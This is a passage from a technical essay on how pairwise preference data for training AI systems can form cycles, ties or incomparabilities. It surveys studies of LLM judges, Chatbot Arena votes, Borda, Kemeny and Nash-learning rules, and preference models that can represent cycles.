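where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches certainty exponentially fast. In the simplest case the constants are the same for any number of judges, but in the general case they depend on that number and on the limits. The formula doesn't give a usable figure for the four or nine responses that a developer might actually have ranked.

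Liu and colleagues prove that when the number of judges is fixed and the number of responses grows, the judges' majorities will almost certainly form a cycle somewhere, even if the population they came from has transitive preferences. The proof uses the Luce model, in which the chance that a judge ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Cycles appear because many of the responses must have almost equal weights when there are very many of them. With only three responses, weighted 3, 2 and 1, the majorities of a large enough crowd will almost certainly follow that order. The theorem is therefore narrower than the paper's conclusion that systems trained with reward models will fail to represent human preferences effectively.

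A single cycle may involve only mediocre responses, so one response may still beat all the others. Liu and colleagues show that this also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows, but much more slowly. With three judges, the probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many responses about halve it.

### Cycles in language models' verdicts

Language model judges can compare every pair in a trio, so researchers can count cycles directly. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that normally ranks language models by their win rate against one fixed *baseline* model. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo each judged every pair of models' replies twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. The table shows how often three models' replies to a single instruction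 formed a cycle.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| A far ahead of B, B and C close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A and B close, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A and B close, B and C close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when the models being compared were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate was close to the 25% expected from guessing, even when the models differed greatly. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the replies reversed at least one of its three preferences.

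Position bias doesn't explain every cycle, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on instructions where the order of the replies affected none of its preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that when replies are about equally good, it may apply different criteria to different pairs, like a judge who considers length in only some comparisons.

Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, instead of showing it once in a random order, reduced non-transitivity for GPT-4-Turbo by 17% to 44%. It didn't help GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose averaged preferences often ended up near 50%. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but led to more cycles, and allowing ties increased both.

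Both judges are now old, and newer ones aren't always more consistent. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates are probably higher than they would be across all trios, because they exclude trios in which one answer had already won twice, making a cycle impossible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports that earlier research found weaker judges to be less transitive, but *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a study in which greater ability didn't consistently help. The same study traced 85% to 90% of transitivity violations to ties. For example, a judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. That breaks transitivity without forming a cycle, so the rate of violations can be much higher than the rate of cycles.

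Many prompts can also produce at least one cycle even when few trios do. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges compared coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed a cycle, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. Eight summaries make 56 trios, so even the lowest rate amounts to nearly one cycle for every two documents. The cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst case, one judge produced 17 cycles among 56 trios, while guessing would produce 14 on average.

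*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved the selection of responses, the ranking of models and later training, and infers that most of the cycles were noise. But Gupta and Kumar found that reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles didn't consistently bring rankings closer to human ones. Even consistent improvement would be weak evidence that the cycles were noise, because a benchmark that rewards a single order could also favour removing real disagreements.

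### From single replies to whole models

Cycles on single instructions mostly disappear when verdicts are averaged across instructions. When Xu and colleagues combined GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on all the instructions, they found no cycle among the 20 models they compared. Cycles appeared only rarely when they showed GPT-4-Turbo each pair just once, in a random order.

The ranking still depended on the baseline. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models had the same position in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but the two tie when either of them is the baseline.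 Such changes don't require a cycle, and chance variation in win rates can be enough to swap two close models.

A *round-robin* tournament avoids the choice of baseline by comparing every model with every other. Xu and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results and compared the ranking with the human one on Chatbot Arena. After they corrected for the judge's preference for long replies, Kendall's correlation, which measures how many pairs two rankings put in the same order, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models, that means 13 of the 190 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 17. The improvement is small, and adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 19 model comparisons instead of one. Xu and colleagues reduced this to about five, with almost the same accuracy, by choosing opponents close to the new model's estimated strength.

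### Cycles in human votes

In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked seven sets of human votes on AI models for transitivity. Five of the sets came from Chatbot Arena. Strong transitivity failed in all seven, moderate transitivity in six and weak transitivity in four. In the four cycles below, each model beats the next and the last beats the first.

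| Votes on | Models in the cycle |
|---|---|
| Arena, generated images | Models B, D and C (names withheld) |
| Arena, questions about images | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Arena, early chatbots | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B-Snoozy |
| Generated videos | AnimateDiff, VideoCrafter2, T2VTurbo |

Gharat and colleagues call such violations "quite common in real-world preference data", but the margins can be tiny. Among the image generators, B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% and C beat B 51%. A standard 95% interval around 52% needs about 2,400 votes to exclude an even split, and one around 51% needs about 9,600. Gharat and colleagues give the win rates without vote counts. For the early chatbots and the video generators, they required only that each pair had been compared at least once, so some of those win rates could be based on just a few votes.

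Chance alone could easily explain the cycle among image generators. Models B, C, D and E all have win rates between 48% and 52% against one another. If the four were equally good, each of their six comparisons would be a coin flip. Only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of results form a consistent ranking, so there would be a 62.5% chance of at least one cycle. In all seven datasets, one model beat every other, so none of the cycles involved the best model.

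Failing to find a cycle calls for the same caution. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, notes that most statistical tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it, so a dataset can pass just because it is small. Toyoda's test instead assumes that weak transitivity fails and checks whether the votes rule this out. The chatbots A, B and C, with 100 comparisons per pair and win rates of 70%, 60% and 65%, pass easily. Their test statistic is 9.1, and anything above 4.23 is significant at the 5% level. If all three observed win rates were 51%, passing would take about 10,600 comparisons per pair. The test also requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which public leaderboards don't have.

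If the same cycles kept recurring among chatbots, a model that allowed for them should predict new votes better than one that doesn't. Bakshi and colleagues report that such models were almost no better at predicting Arena votes that hadn't been used to fit them. Lasting cycles among chatbots are therefore probably rare, or too weak to matter much for prediction. Because this result pools many users and prompts, it doesn't show how often people's judgments of individual replies form cycles.

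Common ways of collecting human judgments don't show how often one person's judgments form a cycle. A vote on Chatbot Arena covers only two replies, and a cycle needs at least three. The people who judged replies for InstructGPT and *CoVal* considered more than two at once, but they ranked them, and a ranking can't contain a cycle even if the same person's pairwise choices would. Rankings of the same replies by many people can reveal majority cycles like Condorcet's. To measure cycles in one person's judgments, researchers would need her to compare all three pairs from a set of three replies separately, and more than once, because a single slip can create or hide a cycle.

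## What can be ranked or chosen when comparisons form a cycle

Suppose judges compare three replies, A, B and C, to one prompt. A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, but a reward model will still score the replies, and the developer may have to choose one. Given these win rates, different methods can rank A first, rank B first, find first and last place equally good for C, or select a mixture of all three.

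### The same win rates in opposite orders

If judges compare each pair 100 times, A wins 130 comparisons (90 against B and 40 against C), C wins 100 and B wins 70. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of these totals, so the ranking is A, C, B. This ranking places A above C and C above B, although judges usually prefer C to A and B to C.

To calculate the scores, set C's score to 0. C wins exactly half its comparisons, so A's score must be as far above zero as B's is below it. If A's score is s, its expected wins match its actual wins when

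100 / (1 + e^−s) + 100 / (1 + e^−2s) = 130,

which gives s = 0.417, or 72 Elo points.

If judges instead compare A with B only ten times, and A wins nine, then A has 49 wins in 110 comparisons, B has 61 in 110, and C still has 100 in 200. The same calculation puts B 35 Elo points above C, and C 35 above A. The ranking has reversed, although each pair's win rate is the same as before.

| | Observed | Fit with 100 comparisons of A and B | Fit with 10 comparisons of A and B |
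|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 69.7% | 40.1% |
| B beats C | 60% | 39.7% | 55.0% |
| C beats A | 60% | 39.7% | 55.0% |
| Ranking | None fits | A, C, B | B, C, A |

Uneven sampling changes which reply comes first here, whereas in the earlier example without a cycle it changed the size of a gap. The order reverses once judges compare A with B less than a quarter as often as the other pairs, because A's large margin over B then adds too few wins to make up for its losses to C.

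A developer could easily cause this by accident. To save money, she might concentrate on close pairs, where each verdict seems most informative, and so collect the fewest verdicts on A and B. The ranking would then depend on her sampling plan as well as on what the judges prefer. She could detect the problem by checking the second fit against the observed win rates, which contradict its prediction that A usually loses to B.

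### Borda and Kemeny

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. With pairwise data, an option's average points equal the sum of its win rates against the other options. A gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, C gets 1.0 and B gets 0.7, so the order is A, C, B.

The Borda order always matches the order of a balanced Bradley–Terry fit. A reply with a higher fitted score has a higher expected win rate against every opponent, and the fit makes each reply's total expected wins equal its actual wins. If judges compare some pairs less often but the win rates don't change, the Borda order stays the same, while the fitted scores can change.

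However, the order of two replies can depend on a third. B comes last, but A is first only because it beats B heavily. If the developer drops B, C ranks first because it beats A by 60% to 40%.

The *Kemeny method* chooses the order that contradicts the fewest verdicts. The table shows all six orders, with 100 verdicts on each pair.

| Order | Majorities overruled | Verdicts contradicted (of 300) |
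|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | C over A | 110 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 110 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 130 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 170 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 190 |
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 190 |

Two orders tie for first place under the Kemeny method, which overrules as few verdicts as possible. Both agree with the strongest majority by putting A above B, but one puts C first and the other puts C last. C would be first if its win rate against A rose to 61%, or last if B's win rate against C rose to 61% instead. A tiny change in the data can therefore move a reply from one end of the ranking to the other. The method also doesn't measure the gaps between replies, and the number of possible orders grows very quickly, reaching about 2.4 billion billion for twenty replies.

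The method also has to use win rates instead of raw counts to avoid the sampling problem. With only ten verdicts on A and B, the order B, C, A contradicts 89 verdicts, fewer than the 101 that each of the two best orders in the table contradicts.

### A voting rule inside the reward model

Developers who train reward models may be using the Borda count without knowing it. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that training a policy on Bradley–Terry rewards, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, selects the reply with the highest Borda score, a result they credit to Siththaranjan and others. This matters most when judges have different preferences and the data doesn't record whose are whose, because the training loss then determines how their disagreement is resolved. The result assumes balanced sampling, as the reversed ranking above shows.

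Even without a cycle, the hidden Borda count can rank another option above the one that a majority prefers. Suppose a user describes a worrying symptom. Reply X bluntly tells her to see a doctor today, Y gives the same advice more gently, and Z is vague. Of the judges, 60% rank them X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, so 60% prefer X to each of the others. But Y has a Borda score of 1.4, X has 1.2 and Z has 0.4, so the reward model scores Y highest.

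This result has some merit, since no judge puts Y last and 40% put X last. But it depends on Z being among the replies. Without Z, the reward model learns to rank X above Y, because 60% of judges prefer X to Y.

Judges can also manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 40% truly prefer the replies in the order Y, X, Z. Their honest verdicts would give X 1.6 points and Y 1.4, but if they pretend to prefer Z to X, X falls to 1.2 and Y wins. Kim and colleagues propose that only a group containing every judge should be able to make a policy always give the group's favourite reply. The Borda count fails this test, because 40% of the judges can make Y the only reply in this example.

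### A mixture that no reply beats

In *Nash learning from human feedback*, the developer trains a *preference model* to estimate the probability that one reply beats another, rather than giving each reply its own score. The developer then looks for the policy whose lowest win rate against any other policy is as high as possible. In game theory, this policy is one side of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

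In the example, the solution is to give A one sixth of the time, B one sixth and C two thirds. Against a policy that always gives A, the mixture wins

1/6 × 50% + 1/6 × 10% + 2/3 × 60% = 50%.

The mixture also wins 50% of the time against B and against C. A policy that always gives A or always gives C can lose 60% of the time, and one that always gives B can lose 90% of the time. Voting theorists call such a mixture a *maximal lottery*. If one reply beats every other, the lottery always gives that reply.

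C gets the largest share because it is the only reply that beats A, and a mixture with more B would lose heavily to A. Oddly, A's share falls as its win rate against B rises. If A beat B only 60% of the time, each reply would get a third, but when A beats B 90% of the time, A gets only a sixth.

Kim and colleagues note that maximal lotteries violate *monotonicity*, the requirement that a reply shouldn't become less likely to be chosen when judges rank it higher. This can happen even when every judge's preferences are consistent. Suppose 20% of judges rank the replies A > B > C, 20% rank them B > A > C, 20% rank them B > C > A, and 40% rank them C > A > B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time, so the lottery chooses each reply with probability one third. If the judges who rank B > A > C move A to the top, A beats B 80% of the time, but the probability of choosing A falls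 to one fifth.

Nash learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The table shows how the penalty's strength, β, affects the result if the starting model gives each reply a third of the time.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 36.4% | 29.9% | 33.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 38.7% | 12.9% | 48.4% |
| None | 16.7% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

With β above about 0.16, the most common reply is A, as under the Borda count. With a weaker penalty, it is C.

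The length of training can have a similar effect. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a simple procedure that repeatedly improves a policy against its previous version. When the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the first round has almost the same effect as training on each reply's average preference, and the cycle begins to affect the policy in the second round. The cyclic part isn't small in the example, but the same change occurs. With β = 0.1, A's share falls from 66.5% after the first round to 37.5% after the second, while C's rises from 24.5% to 59.5%. A developer who stopped after one round would therefore mostly get A, the Borda winner.

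Koriyama and Liang also consider it unduly pessimistic to prepare a policy for the worst possible opponent, since users don't usually choose the competing reply that would make the policy look worst. They suggest choosing each new reply based on the one the user has just seen. In their example, three judges form a Condorcet cycle, so Nash learning gives each of three replies a third of the time. A user who keeps sampling at random needs three tries on average to get her favourite. If the system instead always offers the reply that most judges prefer to the last one, she needs two on average. But she would also need two if the system simply never repeated a reply she had rejected.

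### Why a mixture isn't proportional

If 51% of judges prefer one of two replies, both Nash learning and reward learning without a penalty give that reply every time, so Nash learning's mixtures don't give every group of judges its share. Kim and colleagues object that always giving the majority's choice ignores almost half the judges, and that a tiny shift in opinion would reverse the policy completely.

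A proportional policy would give each reply as often as judges rank it first. Kim and colleagues show that no method can always recover these shares from pairwise win rates. Suppose half the judges rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Now suppose instead that half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both cases, but B is the first choice of no judges in the first case and half the judges in the second.

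Win rates do limit these shares. In the 90/60/60 example, A can be the first choice of at most 40% of judges, because only 40% prefer it to C. The same reasoning limits B to 10% and C to 40%. These limits add up to 90%, so if every judge has a fixed verdict on each pair, at least 10% have no first choice. Those judges' verdicts must form a cycle, so disagreement among consistent judges can't explain the example.

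Kim and colleagues use the possible shares to construct a policy that guarantees each group some representation and satisfies monotonicity. The policy may give replies that most judges reject, even when one reply beats all the others, so they offer a setting that shifts it towards the majority's choice. Their method assumes that every judge has a complete, consistent ranking, so it doesn't apply to the 90/60/60 example. The method also considers only first choices.

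### Preference models that can represent cycles

Nash learning needs a preference model that can represent a cycle. A network that processes two replies together can do this, but comparing every pair among 100 replies means running it 4,950 times, and its prediction may depend on which reply comes first. The General Preference Model, from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, processes each reply once and gives it a list of numbers instead of a single score. Its prediction for two replies always reverses exactly when they are swapped.

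In the simplest version, two numbers describe an arrow with a length L and an angle θ, and

log-odds of i beating j = L_i × L_j × sin(θ_j − θ_i).

A reply beats any reply whose arrow is less than half a turn ahead of its own. If the arrows for A, B and C are 120° apart, each reply beats the next. Arrow lengths of 1.59 for A and B and 0.29 for C reproduce all three win rates in the example. With enough pairs of numbers per reply, the formula can match any set of win rates strictly between 0% and 100%.

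The model scored 100% on four sets of cyclic comparisons, where Bradley–Terry models scored between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the highest score it can get on these cycles is 66.7%. Three of the four Bradley–Terry scores come close to that limit, although the paper describes the Bradley–Terry result as similar to random guessing.

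The researchers constructed these cycles from UltraFeedback's AI-generated ratings instead of observing them in people's choices. They also trained and tested the models on different pairs from the same datasets. The perfect score shows that the model can represent cycles, but it isn't evidence that human judgments contain cycles worth representing.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in the General Preference Model. Suppose replies A, B and C form a cycle, and reply D beats all three. If each reply is represented by one arrow, A, B and C must all lie within half a turn ahead of D, but arrows that form a cycle spread around the whole circle. Using more numbers per reply solves this case, but for any fixed number, some larger cycle causes the same problem.

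Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so D can have a high score. On artificial data with one dominant reply and a cycle among three others, the hybrid model learned to recognise the dominant reply faster than the General Preference Model. Huang and colleagues also constructed these cycles from UltraFeedback.

The next table gives the models' average accuracy on standard benchmarks, using the best version of each type. The smaller base model has 2 billion parameters and the larger has 8 billion.

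| Test | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, smaller, original paper | 74.85% | 82.29% | |
| RewardBench, smaller, retrained by Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% | 82.20% |
| RewardBench, larger, original paper | 90.56% | 91.90% | |
| RewardBench, larger, retrained by Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% | 91.99% |
| RewardBench 2, smaller | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
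| RewardBench 2, larger | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

When Huang and colleagues retrained both types of model, the original gain of 7.4 points with the smaller model fell to 1.2, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model did better. The hybrid's gains over Bradley–Terry range from about 0.9 to 2.4 points, and some of this may be chance. Huang and colleagues constrained the length of the arrows to improve the model, but removing that constraint raised one version's score on RewardBench 2 from 70.67% to 71.25%, higher than any complete hybrid. Most questions in these benchmarks have a right answer, which a single score per reply could identify, so better accuracy doesn't show that the models benefited from representing cycles.

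The results for trained chatbots are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, chatbots trained with the General Preference Model won more often than those trained with Bradley–Terry rewards in all 12 settings. But their replies were longer, and after a correction for length they did worse in 10 of the 12.

Huang and colleagues report that, with the smaller preference model, the final chatbot's length-corrected win rate was 43.00% for the hybrid and 40.08% for Bradley–Terry. With the larger model, the rates were nearly equal, at 40.62% and 40.56%. Ignoring the cyclic part in the first round of training and increasing its weight later raised the hybrid's win rate to 44.75% with the smaller model and 41.90% with the larger one. This suggests that the ordinary scores are a useful starting point, but that part of the gain comes from the training schedule rather than the preference model.

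The hybrid doesn't produce an order for the original example. Splitting the log-odds evenly into a score and a circular part gives scores of 0.60 for A, 0 for C and −0.60 for B. The scores alone give the Borda order A, C, B, but the circular part reverses two of its three pairwise comparisons.

### Choosing without an order

The same win rates could describe three versions of a chatbot. A company that has released A finds that C beats A, so it releases C. It then finds that B beats C and releases B. Finally, it finds that A beats B 90% of the time and releases A again. Each of the three changes won its comparison, but the company now has the version it started with. The champion procedure from the first section also fails here, because the last version to enter always wins.

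The maximal lottery is a defensible choice because no single version beats it on average. To use it, the company assigns each user a version at random in the lottery's proportions. But one user in six then gets B, which loses to A 90% of the time, and two users who ask the same question may get quite different replies. The lottery also only ties with A, B and C, so it isn't an improvement on any of them.

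The shares also don't rank the versions. C has a share of two thirds, but B beats C 60% of the time. Within the cycle, each version can be better than the last without any overall progress. A Borda score would let the company rank the versions, but only if "better" means average success against these particular versions.

Comparisons with versions outside the cycle can still help the company choose or rank versions. If D beats A, B and C, the company can choose D without resolving the cycle, and the maximal lottery would also choose D. Such a choice was possible in all seven of Gharat and colleagues' datasets. If an older version, E, loses to A, B and C, replacing it with any of them is an improvement by the judges' standard. The company can then put D first, E last, and A, B and C between them as an unranked group.

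## Pairs that have no clear answer and priorities that no single pair shows

Two replies can lack an order without being part of a cycle. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether her first novel is ready to send to publishers. Reply A tells her candidly what is wrong with it, and reply B encourages her and suggests one improvement. A judge who values both candour and encouragement may be unable to say which reply is better. If the developer lets the judge choose only A or B, the judge has to pick one anyway.

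### Why a judge may have no verdict

A *tie* is a verdict that neither outcome wins, but it doesn't show why. The two replies may be exactly equal in value. The judge may be *indifferent* because she has no important reason to prefer either, as when two replies differ by one synonym. She may be in *conflict* because she has strong reasons to prefer each, as with A and B. Or the replies may be *incomparable*, so that neither is better and they aren't equal either. More thought may end indifference or conflict, which are states of the judge, but it wouldn't remove incomparability, which is about the replies themselves.

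Philosophers use the *small-improvement argument* to show that options like A and B aren't equal. Suppose the judge finds A neither better nor worse than B. Someone then corrects a spelling mistake in A, making a better reply, A+. If A and B were equal, A+ would also be better than B, because anything better than one of two equal things is better than the other. But correcting a spelling mistake doesn't settle whether candour matters more than encouragement, and the judge still doesn't find A+ better than B. So A and B weren't equal. The argument assumes that the judge's comparisons are correct. A sceptic can answer that one of the two replies is slightly better and the judge can't tell which.

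The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such judges can be right, and calls the options *on a par*. She considers parity a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. She uses an example about artists to argue that parity differs from incomparability. Mozart is clearly more creative than a hopeless painter, whom she calls Talentlessi, so we can compare a composer with a painter. A series of small improvements leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and Chang finds it implausible that any one of them could make the painter incomparable with Mozart. Mozart and Michelangelo must then be comparable, although neither is more creative and they aren't equally creative.

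The philosopher John Broome defends the main rival view, that "better than" is vague, like "bald". On this view there is no fourth relation, only indeterminacy about whether A is better than B. That is because it is indeterminate how much candour counts against encouragement, and any precise weighting would rank one reply above the other or make them equal. Chang objects that people can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, but that stipulating an answer to a hard choice between two careers would leave something unresolved. On either view, a developer who gives A and B equal scores misrepresents them, because A+ would then score above B however slightly it improved on A.

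### What a forced answer records

A judge who has to choose may decide based on a passing consideration. If she answers once, her choice looks like any other preference in the data. If she answers several times and changes her mind, a Bradley–Terry model treats the variation as noise around a small difference in score.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how this makes a rational judge look unreliable. Their judge has two separate scales of value, which could be candour and encouragement. When someone forces her to choose, she combines the scales with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose the weight on candour averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reply A is 6 points ahead on candour and 4 points behind on encouragement, so at the average weight it leads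 by 1. The general formula is

P(A beats B) ≈ Φ(average lead / (0.1 × |lead on candour − lead on encouragement|)),

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal curve below a value. Here it gives Φ(1), or 84%. If a reply instead led by 1 point on both scales, its average lead would be the same, but the judge would pick it every time. A model that assumes equal noise for all pairs would conclude that the first lead was smaller, when the only difference is that the judge's values conflict.

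People seem to experience such conflicts. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines interviews in which 20 people each talked through three decisions about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight did so on at least two of the three decisions. One participant, who had to choose between ten more years for a patient with a dependant and twenty for a patient without any, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

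### Models that allow ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that judges can't detect very small differences, and so declare a tie unless the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold. If a and b are the strengths of A and B (e raised to the power of each score), their formula is

P(A beats B) = a / (a + θb),

where ln θ is the threshold. P(B beats A) has the same form, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. In 1970 Davidson proposed

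P(A beats B) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab)),

which keeps the ratio of A's wins to B's wins at a/b, as in the original model. With θ = 1 or ν = 0, ties disappear and both formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry. The table uses θ = 3 and ν = 1, which make equally strong outcomes tie half the time.

| Strengths | Model | A wins | B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Either | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A nine times as strong | Rao–Kupper | 75.0% | 3.6% | 21.4% |
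| A nine times as strong | Davidson | 56.25% | 6.25% | 37.5% |

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses the Rao–Kupper model to calculate what happens when judges can't declare ties and choose at random instead. In the second row of the table, half of the ties go to each side, so A wins 85.7% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model then makes A six times as strong as B instead of nine, and the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.20 to 1.79. This shrinkage never reverses the order. With θ = 3 it never exceeds 0.51, but it removes about a quarter of the gap between close replies. It would affect reinforcement learning with a penalty, but not best-of-n sampling. If judges resolve ties by picking the longer reply, the order of close replies can change too.

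Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, measured the effect of near-ties on trained policies. Developers often discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. Chen and colleagues kept them in two translation tasks and one summarisation task. For Chinese-to-English translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a near-tie. Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better output marked as the winner, worsened performance on all three tasks. When they marked the same pairs as ties and used the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula, performance didn't fall. Near-ties also kept the policy closer to the starting model, since there is no reason to change the relative probabilities of two equally good outputs.

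Liu, Ge and Zhu also report better results from training with ties, but their tie labels came from language models because human ones were scarce. So neither experiment tests what happens when people declare the ties, or when a tie comes from conflict.

Conflict may not fit these models, because they place tied outcomes close together on one scale. Suppose the judge finds A+ clearly better than A, and a further revision, A++, clearly better than A+, but can't rank any of the three against B. If a clear preference requires a score gap larger than the threshold, A++ must be more than two thresholds above A. But A and A++ must each be within one threshold of B, so they can be at most two thresholds apart. No set of scores fits her verdicts, even without noise.

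### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si explain conflict by *internal pluralism*, the idea that one person judges by several priorities, each with its own authority. The outcomes in their model are whole decision rules, which give an output for every case, such as a recipient for every donated kidney. Each priority has a complete and transitive ranking of all possible rules, and a weight that reflects its importance to the person.

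To compare two outputs in one case, the judge imagines a rule, changes only its output in that case, and considers how much each priority gains or loses. The result may depend on what the rule does in other cases, so she combines the results for all the rules she could imagine, for example by averaging them. She then adds up the weighted evidence for each output separately. If the sum of the two totals is below a first threshold, too little is at stake and she is indifferent. Otherwise, she is in conflict if the difference between the totals, divided by their sum, is below a second threshold. The table sets both thresholds at 0.25.

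| Evidence for first output | Evidence for second | Difference | State of the judge | Bradley–Terry win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Conflict | 62% |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Indifference | 62% |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 | Prefers the first | 97% |

The win rates use the noise level from Flanigan and Si's simulations. A Bradley–Terry model's win rate depends only on the difference between the two outcomes' scores, so a painful choice and a trivial one get the same win rate if that difference is the same.

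Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and every priority is *perfectly separable*, meaning that the strength of its support for an output in one case doesn't depend on any other case. Given any Bradley–Terry scores, they construct a judge whose only priority is to maximise the sum of the scores over all cases. Changing one output changes the sum by the difference between two scores, whatever happens in other cases, so her win rates match the Bradley–Terry ones. Conversely, if every priority is perfectly separable, each output in each case has a fixed value under each priority. The weighted sum of these values is the output's score, and the difference between the judge's two totals is the difference between two such scores. When both thresholds are zero, the win rate depends only on that difference.

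### Priorities that depend on other cases

Priorities about fairness often aren't separable. *Proportionality* means that each group gets a certain share of the benefits, *egalitarianism* means that nobody gets too little, and *equal treatment* means that similar cases get similar outputs. If a chatbot writes a joke about one politician, whether it is even-handed depends on how it responds to a request for a joke about her opponent.

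Flanigan and Si's simplest examples have only two cases. Suppose a city has two grants for two neighbourhoods, North and South, and asks a resident about one grant at a time. The table gives the value of each result under two possible priorities. The last column is minus the sum of the squared differences between each neighbourhood's actual and target shares.

| Rule | Neither should go without | North should get 55% |
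|---|---|---|
| Both grants to North | 0 | −0.405 |
| One grant each | 1 | −0.005 |
| Both grants to South | 0 | −0.605 |

Suppose the resident cares only that neither neighbourhood goes without. Then the first grant should go to North if the second goes to South, and to South if the second goes to North. The city asks her about the first grant without saying where the second will go. The two possibilities favour opposite answers by the same amount, so they cancel. The same happens when the city asks about the second grant, so her answers look like those of someone who doesn't care who gets the money.

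Now suppose this priority has a weight of 0.95, and the resident also has a second priority, with a weight of 0.05, that favours North because her family lives there. The first priority still cancels out, so both answers lean slightly towards North. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model would give North both grants. If the family priority is measured by the share of grants that go to North, giving North both grants is worth 0.05 by the resident's own weights, and one grant each is worth 0.975.

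Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels exactly in every case, no method can recover its weight from any number of comparisons within single cases, even if the developer knows that the priority exists. The proof assumes that the judge treats every rule she could have imagined the same way. A resident who had the city's current policy in mind might give more informative answers, but the developer would have to know what she was imagining.

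A priority that cancels only partly can also be misleading. Suppose the resident's sole priority is that North should get 55% of the money. Giving the first grant to North is better by 0.600 if the second goes to South, but worse by 0.400 if the second goes to North. On average, giving either grant to North is better by 0.100, so the fitted model again gives North everything, although she wanted it to get only 55%.

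The city could avoid both mistakes by asking her to compare whole rules, since she would prefer one grant each over both grants going to North. But with 30 grants there would be more than a billion possible rules, and nobody could review a language model's replies to every possible prompt. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using those descriptions to interpret their comparisons. People would then have to specify part of the target, though they wouldn't have to describe the best rule. The developer would still need to ask other kinds of question to learn the weight of a priority that cancels out exactly.

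### Simulated judges who can't decide

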